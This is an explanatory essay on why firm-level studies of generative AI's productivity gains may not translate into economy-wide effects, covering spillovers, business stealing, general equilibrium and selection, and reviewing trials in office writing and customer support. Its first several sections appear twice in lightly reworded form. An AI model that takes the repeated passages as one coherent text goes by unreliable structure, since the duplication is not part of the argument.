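# Why firm-level AI productivity studies may mislead about economy-wide effects

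## How a gain at one firm can differ from a gain for the economy

Productivity is the output that a worker, a firm or a country gets from its inputs. Economists usually report it as labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, or as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital together. In recent years they have run many trials to test whether generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, makes people more productive at work.

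Many of these trials report large gains. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research by the economist Imas, lists customer-support agents who solved 14 to 15% more problems per hour and programmers who finished a coding exercise 56% faster. But none of these trials measures productivity across a whole country. Syverson (2026) finds the case studies convincing for the businesses they cover, but says nobody can yet be certain whether AI is affecting the economy as a whole, or how large the effect would be.

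Part of that uncertainty exists because the technology is new and measurement is weak. But some of it would remain even with perfect data, because firm-level and economy-wide studies answer different questions. A firm-level estimate is the measured difference between firms or workers that have a technology and comparable ones that do not. The economy-wide effect is the change in total output, productivity or employment, counting everyone the technology affects, including those who never adopted it.

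### What the studies compare

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the tool. For example, half of a group of writers might get a chatbot while the other half works without one. Because the groups were formed by chance, they should have been alike beforehand, so the chatbot probably caused any later difference between them.

Companies seldom assign software at random. More often, a firm gives a tool to one office in January, another in April and a third in July, and researchers compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. Economists call this a staggered roll-out. When firms decide for themselves whether to buy a tool, researchers tend to use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. If output per worker rose 12% at adopting firms and 5% at the rest, the estimated effect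 is 7 percentage points. This assumes that output per worker at the adopting firms would also have risen 5% without the tool.

All of these methods assume that one person's or firm's use of the technology does not affect the comparison group. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. It holds easily for two writers in separate rooms, but usually not for two firms that sell to the same customers. Assigning the technology by lottery does not solve the problem, because a lottery makes the groups alike at the start but cannot stop one from affecting the other afterwards.

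Economists have known for decades that a gain at one firm can differ from a gain for the economy, but they often pass over the problem. *Spillover Effects in Empirical Corporate Finance* (Berg, Reisinger and Streitz, 2020) reviewed 610 articles that the main economics and finance journals published in 2017. Of the 103 that used difference-in-differences, only 22 discussed effects on the comparison group at all, and 17 tried to estimate their size.

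### One equation and two firms

The problem fits in a line of algebra:

change in a firm's outcome = *a* + *b* × (own adoption) + *c* × (share of rivals adopting)

Own adoption is 1 for a firm that has the tool and 0 for a firm that does not. The share of rivals with the tool runs from 0 to 1. So *b* is the effect of a firm's own adoption on that firm, and *c* is the effect on a firm when its rivals go from none having the tool to all having it. Economists call the effect of one firm's adoption on others a spillover. It is harmful when rivals take the firm's customers, and helpful when the firm learns from them or buys from them more cheaply. The term *a* covers whatever happened to all firms alike, including a recession unrelated to AI and changes that AI itself caused, such as a shift in interest rates.

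In a market with many firms, adopters and non-adopters face about the same share of adopting rivals. Comparing the two groups therefore cancels both *a*, the change common to all firms, and the *c* term, the effect of rivals' adoption. That leaves *b*, the effect of a firm's own adoption, which is close to the right number for a manager deciding whether to buy the tool. But if a share *s* of all firms adopts, the average firm's outcome changes by *a* + (*b* + *c*) × *s*, so estimating the effect on the economy requires *b*, *c* and whatever portion of *a* AI caused. Macroeconomists call that portion of *a* the "missing intercept". *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) describes how economy-wide adjustments and policy responses are absorbed by fixed effects, the regression terms that capture anything common to a group or a period.

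In a market with only two firms, A and B each sell 100 units. A adopts an AI tool and then sells 120. The tool's effect on total sales depends on how B's sales changed.

| B's sales afterwards | Measured gap between A and B | Total sales | Market growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 points | 200 | 0% |
| 90 | 30 points | 210 | 5% |
| 100 | 20 points | 220 | 10% |
| 110 | 10 points | 230 | 15% |

Ranking the four cases by the gap alone would reverse their order by market growth. Half of the firms in this market adopted, so a simple scaling-up would estimate the market's growth as half the gap, or 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. That estimate is too high when B loses sales, correct when B's sales don't change, and too low when B's sales grow, as they might if A's advertising brought more shoppers to the street.

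The gap here is *b* minus *c*, because A has no adopting rival and B's only rival has adopted. With hundreds of firms, the gap approaches *b*, which is 20 in every row, so the researcher cannot tell the four worlds apart.

Berg and colleagues give a coffee-shop example in which the effect of one shock depends on how it is measured. A rise in the price of beans hits some shops and not others. Each shop starts with sales of 10 units and loses 4 if the rise hits it, but every shop, hit or not, gains up to 3.6 as the rise hits more of its rivals. Comparing shops within a city gives an effect of −4. If the rise hits 90% of shops in half of the cities and 10% in the other half, pooling all the shops gives an estimate of −1.7. If the rise hits every shop, each one sells 9.6 units instead of 10, an effect of −0.4. With the signs reversed, the shock becomes a cost-cutting tool that adds 4 units to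 a shop's sales if no other shop has it, but only 0.4 to each shop's sales if they all do. With a larger spillover between rivals, the pooled estimate can even have the wrong sign.

The equation also treats *b* and *c* as fixed for simplicity, but they may change as more firms adopt AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, built a model in which large early users of AI gain market share while few other firms use it, then lose some of that gain as smaller firms adopt. In that model, an estimate from the early phase would capture a partly temporary advantage. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of field experiments in online retail, warns that its results may differ once competing platforms deploy similar tools.

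### Business stealing

Business stealing occurs when a firm that adopts AI grows by taking customers from its competitors. Albrecht (2025), in *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression*, compares it to standing up at a concert. A researcher could correctly measure that a person who stands sees better than the person behind, but nobody sees better if everyone stands.

The cleanest measurement comes from a trial of bank loans. For *Indirect Effects of Access to Finance*, Cai and Szeidl (2022) worked with a bank offering a new loan to small shops and service firms in a Chinese city. The city has 78 local markets, each a cluster of firms rather like a mall. In 37 markets, picked at random, loan officers visited 80% of the firms to explain the loan and help with the forms. They visited half the firms in another 10 markets and none in the remaining 31. This variation across markets lets researchers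 estimate *c* as well as *b*. Among the 3,173 firms in the study, a visit raised a firm's sales by roughly 10%, and having all its competitors visited lowered them by roughly 9%. Market revenue hardly changed, but a trial in a single market would have shown only the 10% gain.

The shops used the loans to improve their service and cut their costs, and their customers paid less and were happier with what they got. Cai and Szeidl put the return to the borrower at 74% a year, most of it at the expense of competitors, and the return to society at 60%, most of it in gains to consumers. Total sales in the market stayed flat, so sales figures alone would have missed nearly all of this benefit. A negative *c* on sales therefore means that the adopters' growth overstates the growth of the market, but it doesn't show whether buyers are better off.

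*c* is not always negative. McKenzie and Puerto (2021), in *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs*, ran a similar trial in Kenya that offered business training instead of loans. Three years later, the trained owners were selling more, the effect on their competitors was too small to distinguish from zero, and the markets as a whole had grown. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, fitted an equation like the one above to French manufacturers and found that *c* was negative. Competitors of the firms that bought robots lost more jobs than those firms added.

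There is some evidence that AI has helpful spillovers. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records to trace AI specialists as they changed employers. They found that US companies benefit substantially from other companies' AI investments through the people who move between them. Comparing companies that invested in AI with companies that did not would then understate the gain, because some of the companies that did not invest still benefited by hiring people from those that did.

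### General equilibrium

A law firm that drafts contracts in half the time can keep charging the old fee if its competitors are no faster. If every law firm speeds up, the fee falls, clients order more contracts, and some lawyers move to other work. General equilibrium is the outcome after prices, wages, demand and jobs across the economy have all adjusted to a change like this.

Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, use an industry that resembles farming to show how much price changes can distort a study's result. Suppose a new technique raises a farm's harvest by 10%, and people eat about the same amount of bread whatever it costs, so the price of grain falls by a little less than 2% for every 1% of extra grain. If half of the farms adopt the technique, the total harvest grows 5% and the price drops about 9%. Adopting farms sell 10% more grain at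 the lower price, so their revenue is about unchanged, while the other farms' revenue falls 9%. A difference-in-differences study of revenue would show a gain of 9 points from adoption, although no farm's revenue has risen. Once all farms adopt, the price is down about 17% and every farm's revenue is down 9%, but the country has 10% more grain.

People often confuse three quantities in that example: the gap between adopters and others (+9 points), the effect on the adopters themselves (about zero), and the effect of adoption by the whole market (−9%). A small trial can accurately measure the effect on its own adopters, but it gives no information about the effect of adoption by the whole market. If ten farms out of ten thousand get the technique, the price of grain barely moves and the comparison farms are almost unaffected, as the study assumes. The estimate of 10% more revenue is then correct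 for those ten farms, but the effect is −9% when all ten thousand adopt.

General equilibrium can shrink or enlarge an effect. Albrecht's main case is the research on Chinese imports by the economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who compared US regions that made the same goods as China with regions that did not. Scaling the regional difference up to the whole country gave a loss of about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. Other economists have since tried to estimate the effects this comparison leaves out. One model, in which a shrinking factory town hurts the firms around it, gave a loss of 2.2 million jobs. Another, in which people adjust how much they work, gave a gain of about 1.5 million. The regional data cannot show which model is right, because the models disagree only about effects common to all regions.

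### Selection

Selection refers to the ways in which the firms, workers or tasks in a study differ from those to which someone applies the result. It causes two problems. First, adopters may have been doing better than others before they adopted, so a plain comparison attributes their earlier advantage to the tool. (They may also have been doing worse and bought the tool for that reason.) Second, the people in a trial may be unlike the people outside it. Assigning the tool by lottery solves the first problem but not the second.

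Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea and found that motivated and well-educated workers were more likely to use AI at work, even within the same occupation. Comparing users with non-users would therefore partly measure motivation. Imas points out that participants in trials often receive instructions to use the tool and training in how to use it. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, only 36% of workers felt they had received proper training. Trials with trained users measure what AI can do under good conditions, and an economy where many workers taught themselves may gain less.

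### Saved time and gained sales

How much business stealing matters depends on what the researchers measured. Sales are the most affected, because one firm's extra sale can be a sale that its rival lost. Employment is nearly as affected, because a firm that takes its rival's customers often needs more staff to serve them, while the rival needs fewer. TFP can also mislead. Most firm data record the value of sales and not the number of units, so researchers can usually compute only "revenue TFP", which also reflects prices. A firm that persuades its customers to pay 5% more for the same product shows higher revenue TFP without producing any more, while a firm that passes its savings on to its customers through lower prices may show no increase.

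If a support agent uses AI to answer a question in eight minutes instead of ten, no agent at another company becomes slower, so the two minutes are a real saving. A study that compares agents who have the tool with colleagues still waiting for it may underestimate the saving, because those colleagues may pick up tricks from the agents who have it. The value of the saving to the economy depends on how the time is used.

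According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), economists at the European Central Bank found that 52% of workers in their survey of 11 euro area countries now use AI on the job, and that the median user reports saving three hours a week. Someone on a 40-hour week could then produce the same output in 37 hours, a potential gain of about 8% in output per hour. Total output rises only if the worker uses the saved hours to do more work. If the worker goes home early and the employer records 37 hours, output per hour rises by 8% but total output stays the same. If the worker spends the three hours at the desk reading the news, neither recorded hours nor output changes, so the time saved doesn't show up in the statistics.

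Suh and Oh asked workers how much less time each task took with AI and, separately, how much they now produced if their earlier output counted as 100. Those who had used AI in the past week saved 3.8% of their working time on average, or 1.4% when spread over all workers. The correlation between time saved and change in output was almost zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly take the saving as leisure on the job. I put less weight on the exact correlation than on the general finding, because few people can say whether their output has risen by 5% or 10%, and errors in their answers pull the correlation towards zero.

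## How a gain at one firm can differ from a gain for the economy

Productivity is how much output a worker, firm or country produces from its inputs. Economists usually report it as labour productivity (output per hour worked) or total factor productivity (TFP, output relative to labour and capital combined). Over the past few years, they have run many trials to test whether generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, makes workers more productive.

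Many of these trials report large gains. The economist Imas's running review of the research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, lists customer-support agents who solved 14 to 15% more problems per hour and programmers who finished a coding exercise 56% faster. But none of these trials measures a whole economy. Syverson (2026) finds the case studies convincing for the businesses they cover, but adds that nobody can yet be certain whether AI is affecting the economy as a whole, or by how much.

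Part of that uncertainty comes from the newness of the technology and from weak measurement, but some would remain even with perfect data, because firm-level and economy-wide studies measure different things. Firm-level studies measure the difference between firms or workers that have a technology and comparable ones that do not. The economy-wide effect is the change in total output, productivity or employment across everyone the technology affects, including those who never adopted it.

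### What the studies compare

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the tool. For example, they might give a chatbot to half of a group of writers and have the other half work without one. Random assignment should make the two groups similar beforehand, so the chatbot probably caused any later difference between them.

Companies seldom assign software at random. More often a firm introduces a tool in one office in January, another in April and a third in July, and researchers compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. Economists call this a staggered roll-out. When there was no planned roll-out and some firms simply bought the tool, researchers tend to use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. If output per worker rose 12% at adopting firms and 5% at the rest, the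 estimated effect is 7 percentage points. The 5% serves as an estimate of how much output per worker would have risen at the adopting firms without the tool.

All of these methods assume that the technology does not affect the comparison group, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. This holds for two writers working in separate rooms, but usually not for two firms that sell to the same customers. Assigning the technology by lottery does not solve the problem, because a lottery makes the groups similar at the start but cannot stop one from affecting the other afterwards.

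Economists have known for decades that a gain at one firm can differ from a gain for the economy, but their studies often don't address it. Berg, Reisinger and Streitz (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Empirical Corporate Finance*, reviewed 610 articles published in the main economics and finance journals in 2017. Of the 103 that used difference-in-differences, only 22 discussed effects on the comparison group, and 17 estimated their size.

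### One equation and two firms

The problem fits in a line of algebra:

change in a firm's outcome = *a* + *b* × (own adoption) + *c* × (share of rivals adopting)

Own adoption is 1 for a firm that has the tool and 0 for a firm that does not. The share of rivals with the tool runs from 0 to 1. So *b* is the effect of a firm's own adoption on that firm, and *c* is the effect on a firm when its rivals go from none having the tool to all having it. Economists call the effect of one firm's adoption on other firms a spillover. A spillover harms a firm when rivals take its customers, and helps when the firm learns from rivals or buys from them at lower prices. The term *a* includes whatever affected all firms alike, whether unrelated to AI, such as a recession with other causes, or set off by AI itself, such as a shift in interest rates.

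In a market with many firms, adopters and non-adopters face about the same share of adopting rivals, so subtracting one group's outcome from the other's cancels both *a* and the *c* term and leaves *b*. That is close to the right number for a manager deciding whether to buy the tool, but it is only part of the effect on the economy. If a share *s* of all firms adopts, the average firm's outcome changes by *a* + (*b* + *c*) × *s*, so estimating AI's economy-wide effect requires *b*, *c* and whatever portion of *a* AI caused. Macroeconomists call the portion lost in the subtraction the "missing intercept". *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) describes how economy-wide adjustments and policy responses are absorbed by fixed effects, the regression terms that capture anything common to a group or a period.

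In a market with only two firms, A and B, each sells 100 units. A adopts an AI tool and sells 120. Total sales rise by 20 if B still sells 100, but don't change if B's sales fall to 80.

| B's sales afterwards | Measured gap between A and B | Total sales | Market growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 points | 200 | 0% |
| 90 | 30 points | 210 | 5% |
| 100 | 20 points | 220 | 10% |
| 110 | 10 points | 230 | 15% |

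Ranking the four cases by the gap alone would put them in the reverse order of their market growth. Half of the firms in this market adopted, so a simple scaling-up would estimate market growth at half the gap: 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. That estimate is too high when B loses sales, correct when B's sales don't change, and too low when B gains sales, as it might if A's advertising brought more shoppers to the street.

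The gap here is *b* minus *c*, because A has no adopting rival and B's only rival has adopted. With hundreds of firms, the gap approaches *b*, which is 20 in every row, so the researcher can't tell the four worlds apart.

Berg and colleagues use a coffee-shop example to show how the measured effect of a shock depends on the comparison. A rise in the price of beans affects some shops but not others. Each shop starts with sales of 10 units and loses 4 if the rise affects it, but any shop gains up to 3.6 units as the rise affects more of its rivals. Comparing affected and unaffected shops within a city gives an effect of −4. If the rise affects 90% of shops in half of the cities and 10% in the other half, pooling all the shops gives an estimate of −1.7, and with a larger spillover between shops the pooled estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the rise affects every shop, each one sells 9.6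 units instead of 10, an effect of −0.4. With the signs reversed, the example describes a cost-cutting tool that adds 4 units to a shop's sales if no other shop has it, but 0.4 if they all do.

The equation also treats *b* and *c* as fixed for simplicity, but they may change as AI spreads. In the model in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), large early users of AI gain market share while few other firms have it, then lose some of that share as smaller firms adopt. An estimate from the early phase would therefore measure a partly temporary advantage. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports a set of field experiments in online retail, similarly warns that its results may differ once competing platforms deploy the same kind of tools.

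### Business stealing

Business stealing occurs when an adopting firm grows by taking customers from its competitors. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Albrecht, 2025) uses the example of standing up at a concert. A researcher could correctly measure that a person who stands sees better than the person behind, but if everyone stands, nobody sees better.

*Indirect Effects of Access to Finance* (Cai and Szeidl, 2022) provides an unusually clean measurement from a trial of a new bank loan for small shops and service firms in a Chinese city. The city has 78 local markets, each a cluster of firms. In 37 randomly chosen markets, loan officers visited 80% of the firms to explain the loan and help with the forms. They visited half the firms in another 10 markets and none in the remaining 31. This variation across markets makes it possible to estimate *c* as well as *b*. Among the 3,173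 firms in the study, a visit raised a firm's sales by roughly 10%, and having all its competitors visited lowered them by roughly 9%. Market revenue hardly changed. A trial in a single market would have shown the 10% gain but not the loss to competitors.

The shops used the loans to improve their service and cut their costs, and their customers paid less and were more satisfied. Cai and Szeidl estimate the annual return at 74% for the borrower, mostly at competitors' expense, and 60% for society, mostly from gains to consumers. Total market sales stayed flat, so they would not have shown these gains. A negative *c* on sales therefore means that adopters' growth overstates the market's growth, but it doesn't show whether buyers are better off.

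The value of *c* is also not always negative. McKenzie and Puerto (2021), in *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs*, ran a similar trial in Kenya with business training instead of loans. Three years later, the trained owners were selling more, the effect on their competitors was too small to distinguish from zero, and the markets as a whole had grown. By contrast, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, fitted an equation like the one above to French manufacturing data and found that competitors of the firms that bought robots lost more jobs than the buyers added.

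Whether one firm's gain from AI helps or hurts other firms is still an open question in most industries. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also examines whole product categories, because online shops with AI tools may grow by creating new activity, by taking business from shops without them, or both. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) provides some evidence of helpful spillovers. It uses more than 460 million job records to trace AI specialists as they changed jobs, and finds that US companies benefit substantially from other companies' AI investments through the people who move between them. Comparing companies that invest in AI with those that don't would then understate the gain, because some of the non-investors had acquired the knowledge by hiring these people.

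### General equilibrium

A law firm that drafts contracts in half the time can keep charging the old fee if other firms haven't sped up too. When every law firm does it, the fee falls, clients order more contracts, and some lawyers move to other work. General equilibrium is the outcome after prices, wages, demand and jobs across the economy have adjusted to a change like this.

Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, show how much this can distort a result, using an industry that resembles farming. Suppose a new technique raises a farm's harvest by 10%, and people eat about the same amount of bread whatever it costs, so the price of grain falls by a little less than 2% for every 1% of extra grain. If half of the farms adopt the technique, the total harvest grows 5% and the price drops about 9%. Adopting farms sell 10% more grain at the lower price, so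 their revenue is about unchanged, while the other farms lose 9%. A difference-in-differences study would report a 9-point revenue gain from adoption, although no farm's revenue has risen. Once all farms adopt, the price is down about 17% and every farm's revenue is down 9%, but the country has 10% more grain.

That example contains three quantities that people often confuse: the gap between adopters and others (+9 points), the effect on the adopters themselves (about zero), and the effect of adoption by the whole market (−9%). A small trial can accurately measure the effect on adopters, but it gives no information about the effect of adoption by the whole market. If ten farms out of ten thousand get the technique, the price of grain does not move, so the comparison farms are unaffected and the assumption behind the study holds almost perfectly. The measured 10% gain in revenue is correct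 for the ten farms, but it is 19 points above the change in revenue when all ten thousand adopt.

These adjustments can enlarge an effect as well as shrink it. Albrecht's main case is the research on Chinese imports by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who compared US regions that made the same goods as China with regions that did not. Scaling the regional difference up to the whole country gave a loss of about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. Other economists have since tried to model the effects that the comparison leaves out. One model, in which a shrinking factory town hurts the firms around it, gave a loss of 2.2 million jobs. Another, in which people adjust how much they work, gave a gain of about 1.5 million jobs. The regional comparison cannot show which model is right, because it leaves out whatever affected all regions equally.

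### Selection

Selection refers to the ways the firms, workers or tasks in a study differ from those the result is applied to. Adopters of an AI tool may already have been doing better than others, so a simple comparison would credit the tool with their head start. They may also have been doing worse and bought the tool for that reason. Assigning the tool at random solves this problem, but it cannot make the people in a trial resemble the people outside it.

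Both problems affect AI research. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea and found that motivated and well-educated workers were more likely to use AI at work, even within the same occupation. Comparing users with non-users would therefore partly measure motivation. Imas points out that participants in trials are often told to use the tool and trained to use it. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, only 36% of workers felt they had received proper training. Trials with trained users show what AI can do under good conditions, and the gains may be smaller in an economy where many workers taught themselves.

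### Saved time and gained sales

How much business stealing matters depends on what the researchers measured. It affects sales most, because one firm's extra sales can all come from its rivals. It affects employment nearly as much, since a firm that takes a rival's customers often needs more staff to serve them, and the rival needs fewer. TFP can also mislead. Most firm data record the value of sales and not the number of units, so researchers can compute only "revenue TFP", which mixes in prices. A firm that persuades its customers to pay 5% more for the same product shows higher revenue TFP without making anything extra, while a firm that passes all its savings on to its customers may show no gain in revenue TFP.

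If an AI tool lets a support agent answer a question in eight minutes instead of ten, no agent at another company becomes slower, so the two minutes are a real saving. Comparing agents who have the tool with colleagues still waiting for it can underestimate this saving, because those waiting may pick up tricks from those who have it. Its value to the economy depends on how the saved time is used.

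Time saved with AI raises total output only if workers use it to do more work. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), economists at the European Central Bank found that 52% of workers surveyed in 11 euro area countries use AI on the job, and that users report saving a median of three hours a week. Someone on a 40-hour week could then produce the same output in 37 hours, a potential gain of about 8% in output per hour. If the worker goes home early and the employer records 37 hours, output per hour rises by 8% but total output stays the same. If the worker spends the three hours reading the news at the desk, neither recorded hours nor output changes, so measured productivity doesn't change either.

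Suh and Oh asked workers how much less time each task took with AI and, separately, how much they now produced if their earlier output counted as 100. Those who had used AI in the past week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged over all workers. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly use the saved time for leisure on the job. The exact correlation is somewhat doubtful, because few people can tell whether their output is now 105 or 110, and errors in the answers pull a correlation towards zero.

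*AI and the Extended Workday*, by contrast, uses time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and reports that people in occupations more exposed to AI work longer hours and have less free time, especially where competition leaves them little bargaining power. This and the earlier finding can both be true, because the earlier one concerns slack within the paid day rather than the length of the day. The diaries also show only an association, which may have other causes.

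Even when a firm uses the hours it saves to produce more, it has to find buyers for the extra output. An agency whose copywriters draft a third faster can take on more clients. If those clients come from another agency, the time saving is still real, but the growth in sales is business stealing, and the economy gains only if the second agency's idle copywriters find other useful work. Economists who turn task savings into a national figure with Hulten's theorem, a rule that weights each saving by its share of the economy, generally assume that workers idled in this way find such work.

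## Trials in writing, office work and customer support

To apply Hulten's theorem, economists need to know how much time AI saves on a given task, and they get that number from trials. One of the earliest trials tested ChatGPT on everyday office writing in January and February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released the chatbot.

### Short business texts

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT economists Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each participant wrote two pieces typical of their job, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, and each piece involved 20 to 30 minutes of work. After the first piece, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and could use it on the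 second. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for a tool. Three experienced people from the writer's occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

The comparison group took 27 minutes to write the second piece and received an average grade of 3.8, while the ChatGPT group took 17 minutes and averaged 4.5. After adjusting for how each person did on the first piece, Noy and Zhang estimate that access to ChatGPT cut writing time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Someone who needs 40% less time for each text can write 67% more of them in an hour. The effect of actually using ChatGPT was probably larger than these estimates, because a fifth of the people who had permission didn't use it and 10 to 20% of the comparison group did.

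ChatGPT did most of the writing. A third of the group handed in its text unedited, and most of those who edited it were active for two minutes or less after pasting it in. Their work earned no higher grades than ChatGPT's raw output. That helps explain why ChatGPT helped weak writers most. In the comparison group, people who did well on the first piece tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.41), but this tendency was weaker among people with ChatGPT (0.14).

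Noy and Zhang could not observe what an employer does with the time saved. They paid by the piece, so anyone who finished early kept the ten minutes. A salaried employee has less reason to hurry, and may even benefit from being seen to work hard. The tasks also suited ChatGPT, since they required clear, general prose and no inside knowledge of a company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT in their jobs said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked such knowledge. Noy and Zhang expect the effect in real jobs to be somewhat smaller than in their experiment.

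Nobody had to buy the texts, either, and an agency that writes faster needs more clients to sell more work. Noy and Zhang think that cheaper programming could attract many new buyers, but they are less sure about advertising. The graders also judged the quality of each text by itself, whereas a newspaper editor chooses among competing press releases. If every company's release gets 18% better, the newspaper has no more space to print them. Clearer texts would still save readers time, but any improvement that only helps one text beat another cancels out, as it would for cover letters competing for one job.

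### Support agents at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 customer support agents doing their ordinary jobs. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for a large US company that sells software to small businesses. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model than the one behind ChatGPT, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant monitors the chat and suggests replies and links to technical documents. The agent can send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

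Agents got the assistant in stages because each needed a three-hour training session and only two people ran the sessions. Managers scheduled the agents and tried to send members of the same team to different sessions. Selection can distort a raw comparison between agents with and without the assistant. Agents with it solved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never got it solved 1.7, a gap of 47%, but the agents who got it had been solving 2.0 an hour beforehand. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the month and the location, the effect is 24%. It falls to 15% when they also compare each agent with their own earlier record and allow for growing experience. So about two thirds of the raw gap came from something other than the assistant. In a small pilot in August 2020, the company gave the assistant to about 25 randomly chosen agents, and their gains were similar.

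Part of the 15% comes from shorter chats, which took 3.7 minutes (8.5%) less than the usual 43. The rest comes mostly from agents handling more chats at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed. The weakest fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, while the strongest fifth showed no significant change.

The 15% could be too high because of how the company assigns work. Each incoming chat goes to a free agent, so an agent who finishes sooner takes a customer whom a slower colleague would otherwise have answered. While customers are queueing, this doesn't reduce the colleague's output. In a quiet hour, though, the colleague sits idle and solves fewer problems, so the gap between the two widens although no more customers get help. This would be business stealing inside one company. It should hardly affect the time a single chat takes, so if the queue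 was often empty, the 8.5% is the safer figure.

### How the assistant spreads the best agents' knowledge

The developer trained GPT-3 further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those by top performers. Each chat was labelled with its outcome, such as how long it took and whether it solved the customer's problem. The model learned habits that good agents can seldom put into words, such as which question to ask before proposing a fix. A new agent with an unfamiliar problem then sees a suggestion close to what a top performer would write.

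Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the gains come from this kind of copying. Time savings were largest, at 14%, on moderately rare problems. A single agent seldom meets these, but they appear often enough in the company's records for the model to learn from them. Weak agents also came to write more like strong ones. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the two groups' chats scored 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it.

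When software failures took the assistant offline for a few minutes or hours, agents who had worked with it for several months still finished chats faster than before they got it. Agents who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no improvement. Failures were rare and the estimates are noisy, but they suggest that agents had learned something from the assistant that they could use without it.

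That learning complicates the comparison between agents with and without the assistant. The average share of a team's active agents who had it rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021, so agents still waiting for it worked alongside more and more people who wrote like the company's best. If they copied any of that writing, the 15% estimate is too low.

An estimate for the strongest agents alone is near zero because their own speed hardly changed and the quality of their work fell slightly. That estimate leaves out their chats, which supplied much of what the novices gained. A firm that employs only veterans would get little from the same tool, and a firm without outstanding agents would have little to copy. Support centres have many novices because, by industry estimates, 60% of agents leave each year, but many other occupations do not have as many.

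Later versions of the assistant may also have fewer original solutions to learn from, because top agents increasingly followed its suggestions even though the quality of their work slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this effect. Agents who joined later, and so used a more recent version, gained as much in their first month as earlier ones had. But the data cover only the first months of the tool's use.

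Agents earn bonuses by hitting targets such as chats per hour, and managers at the company put these bonuses at 20 to 40% of take-home pay. The managers said that companies commonly raise the targets once too many people reach them, which economists call a ratchet effect. A higher target would cut the bonus of a top agent whose speed had not changed, and of any agent still waiting for the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had no data on pay, suggest that firms may need to reward people whose work trains the model.

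Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Employers therefore have less reason to pay extra for experience. If many support centres buy such a tool, experienced agents' pay could fall across the occupation, including at firms that never adopted it. A comparison inside one company would not show this, because pay would fall for agents with and without the tool alike.

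### A much smaller effect at Alibaba

A larger trial with random assignment found a much smaller effect. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, which gave an AI assistant for four weeks to 2,895 of 5,940 support agents, chosen at random. The agents, all in their first year in the job, handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

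| | US software company | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | GPT-3 | Alibaba's Qwen |
| Period | mainly autumn 2020 and winter 2021 | January and February 2024 |
| Average chat before or during the study | 43 minutes | just under 8 minutes |
| Change in length of chat | −8.5% | −1.1% |
| Problems solved | share solved up 1.3 points, possibly by chance | no change in repeat contacts |
| Customers' ratings | no real change | up 0.04 points on a five-point scale |
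| Best agents | little change in speed, slightly lower quality | lower ratings, more repeat contacts |

The newer tool had the smaller effect, so the difference probably comes from the work. Alibaba's assistant mainly helps agents identify the problem, which takes about 36 seconds of an eight-minute chat. It cut that stage by 7.9%, or three seconds. Agents already had a searchable library of standard replies, which does some of the same job, and they used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%, still less than half the figure at the software company. Applying the US result to support agents worldwide would ignore these differences in the work.

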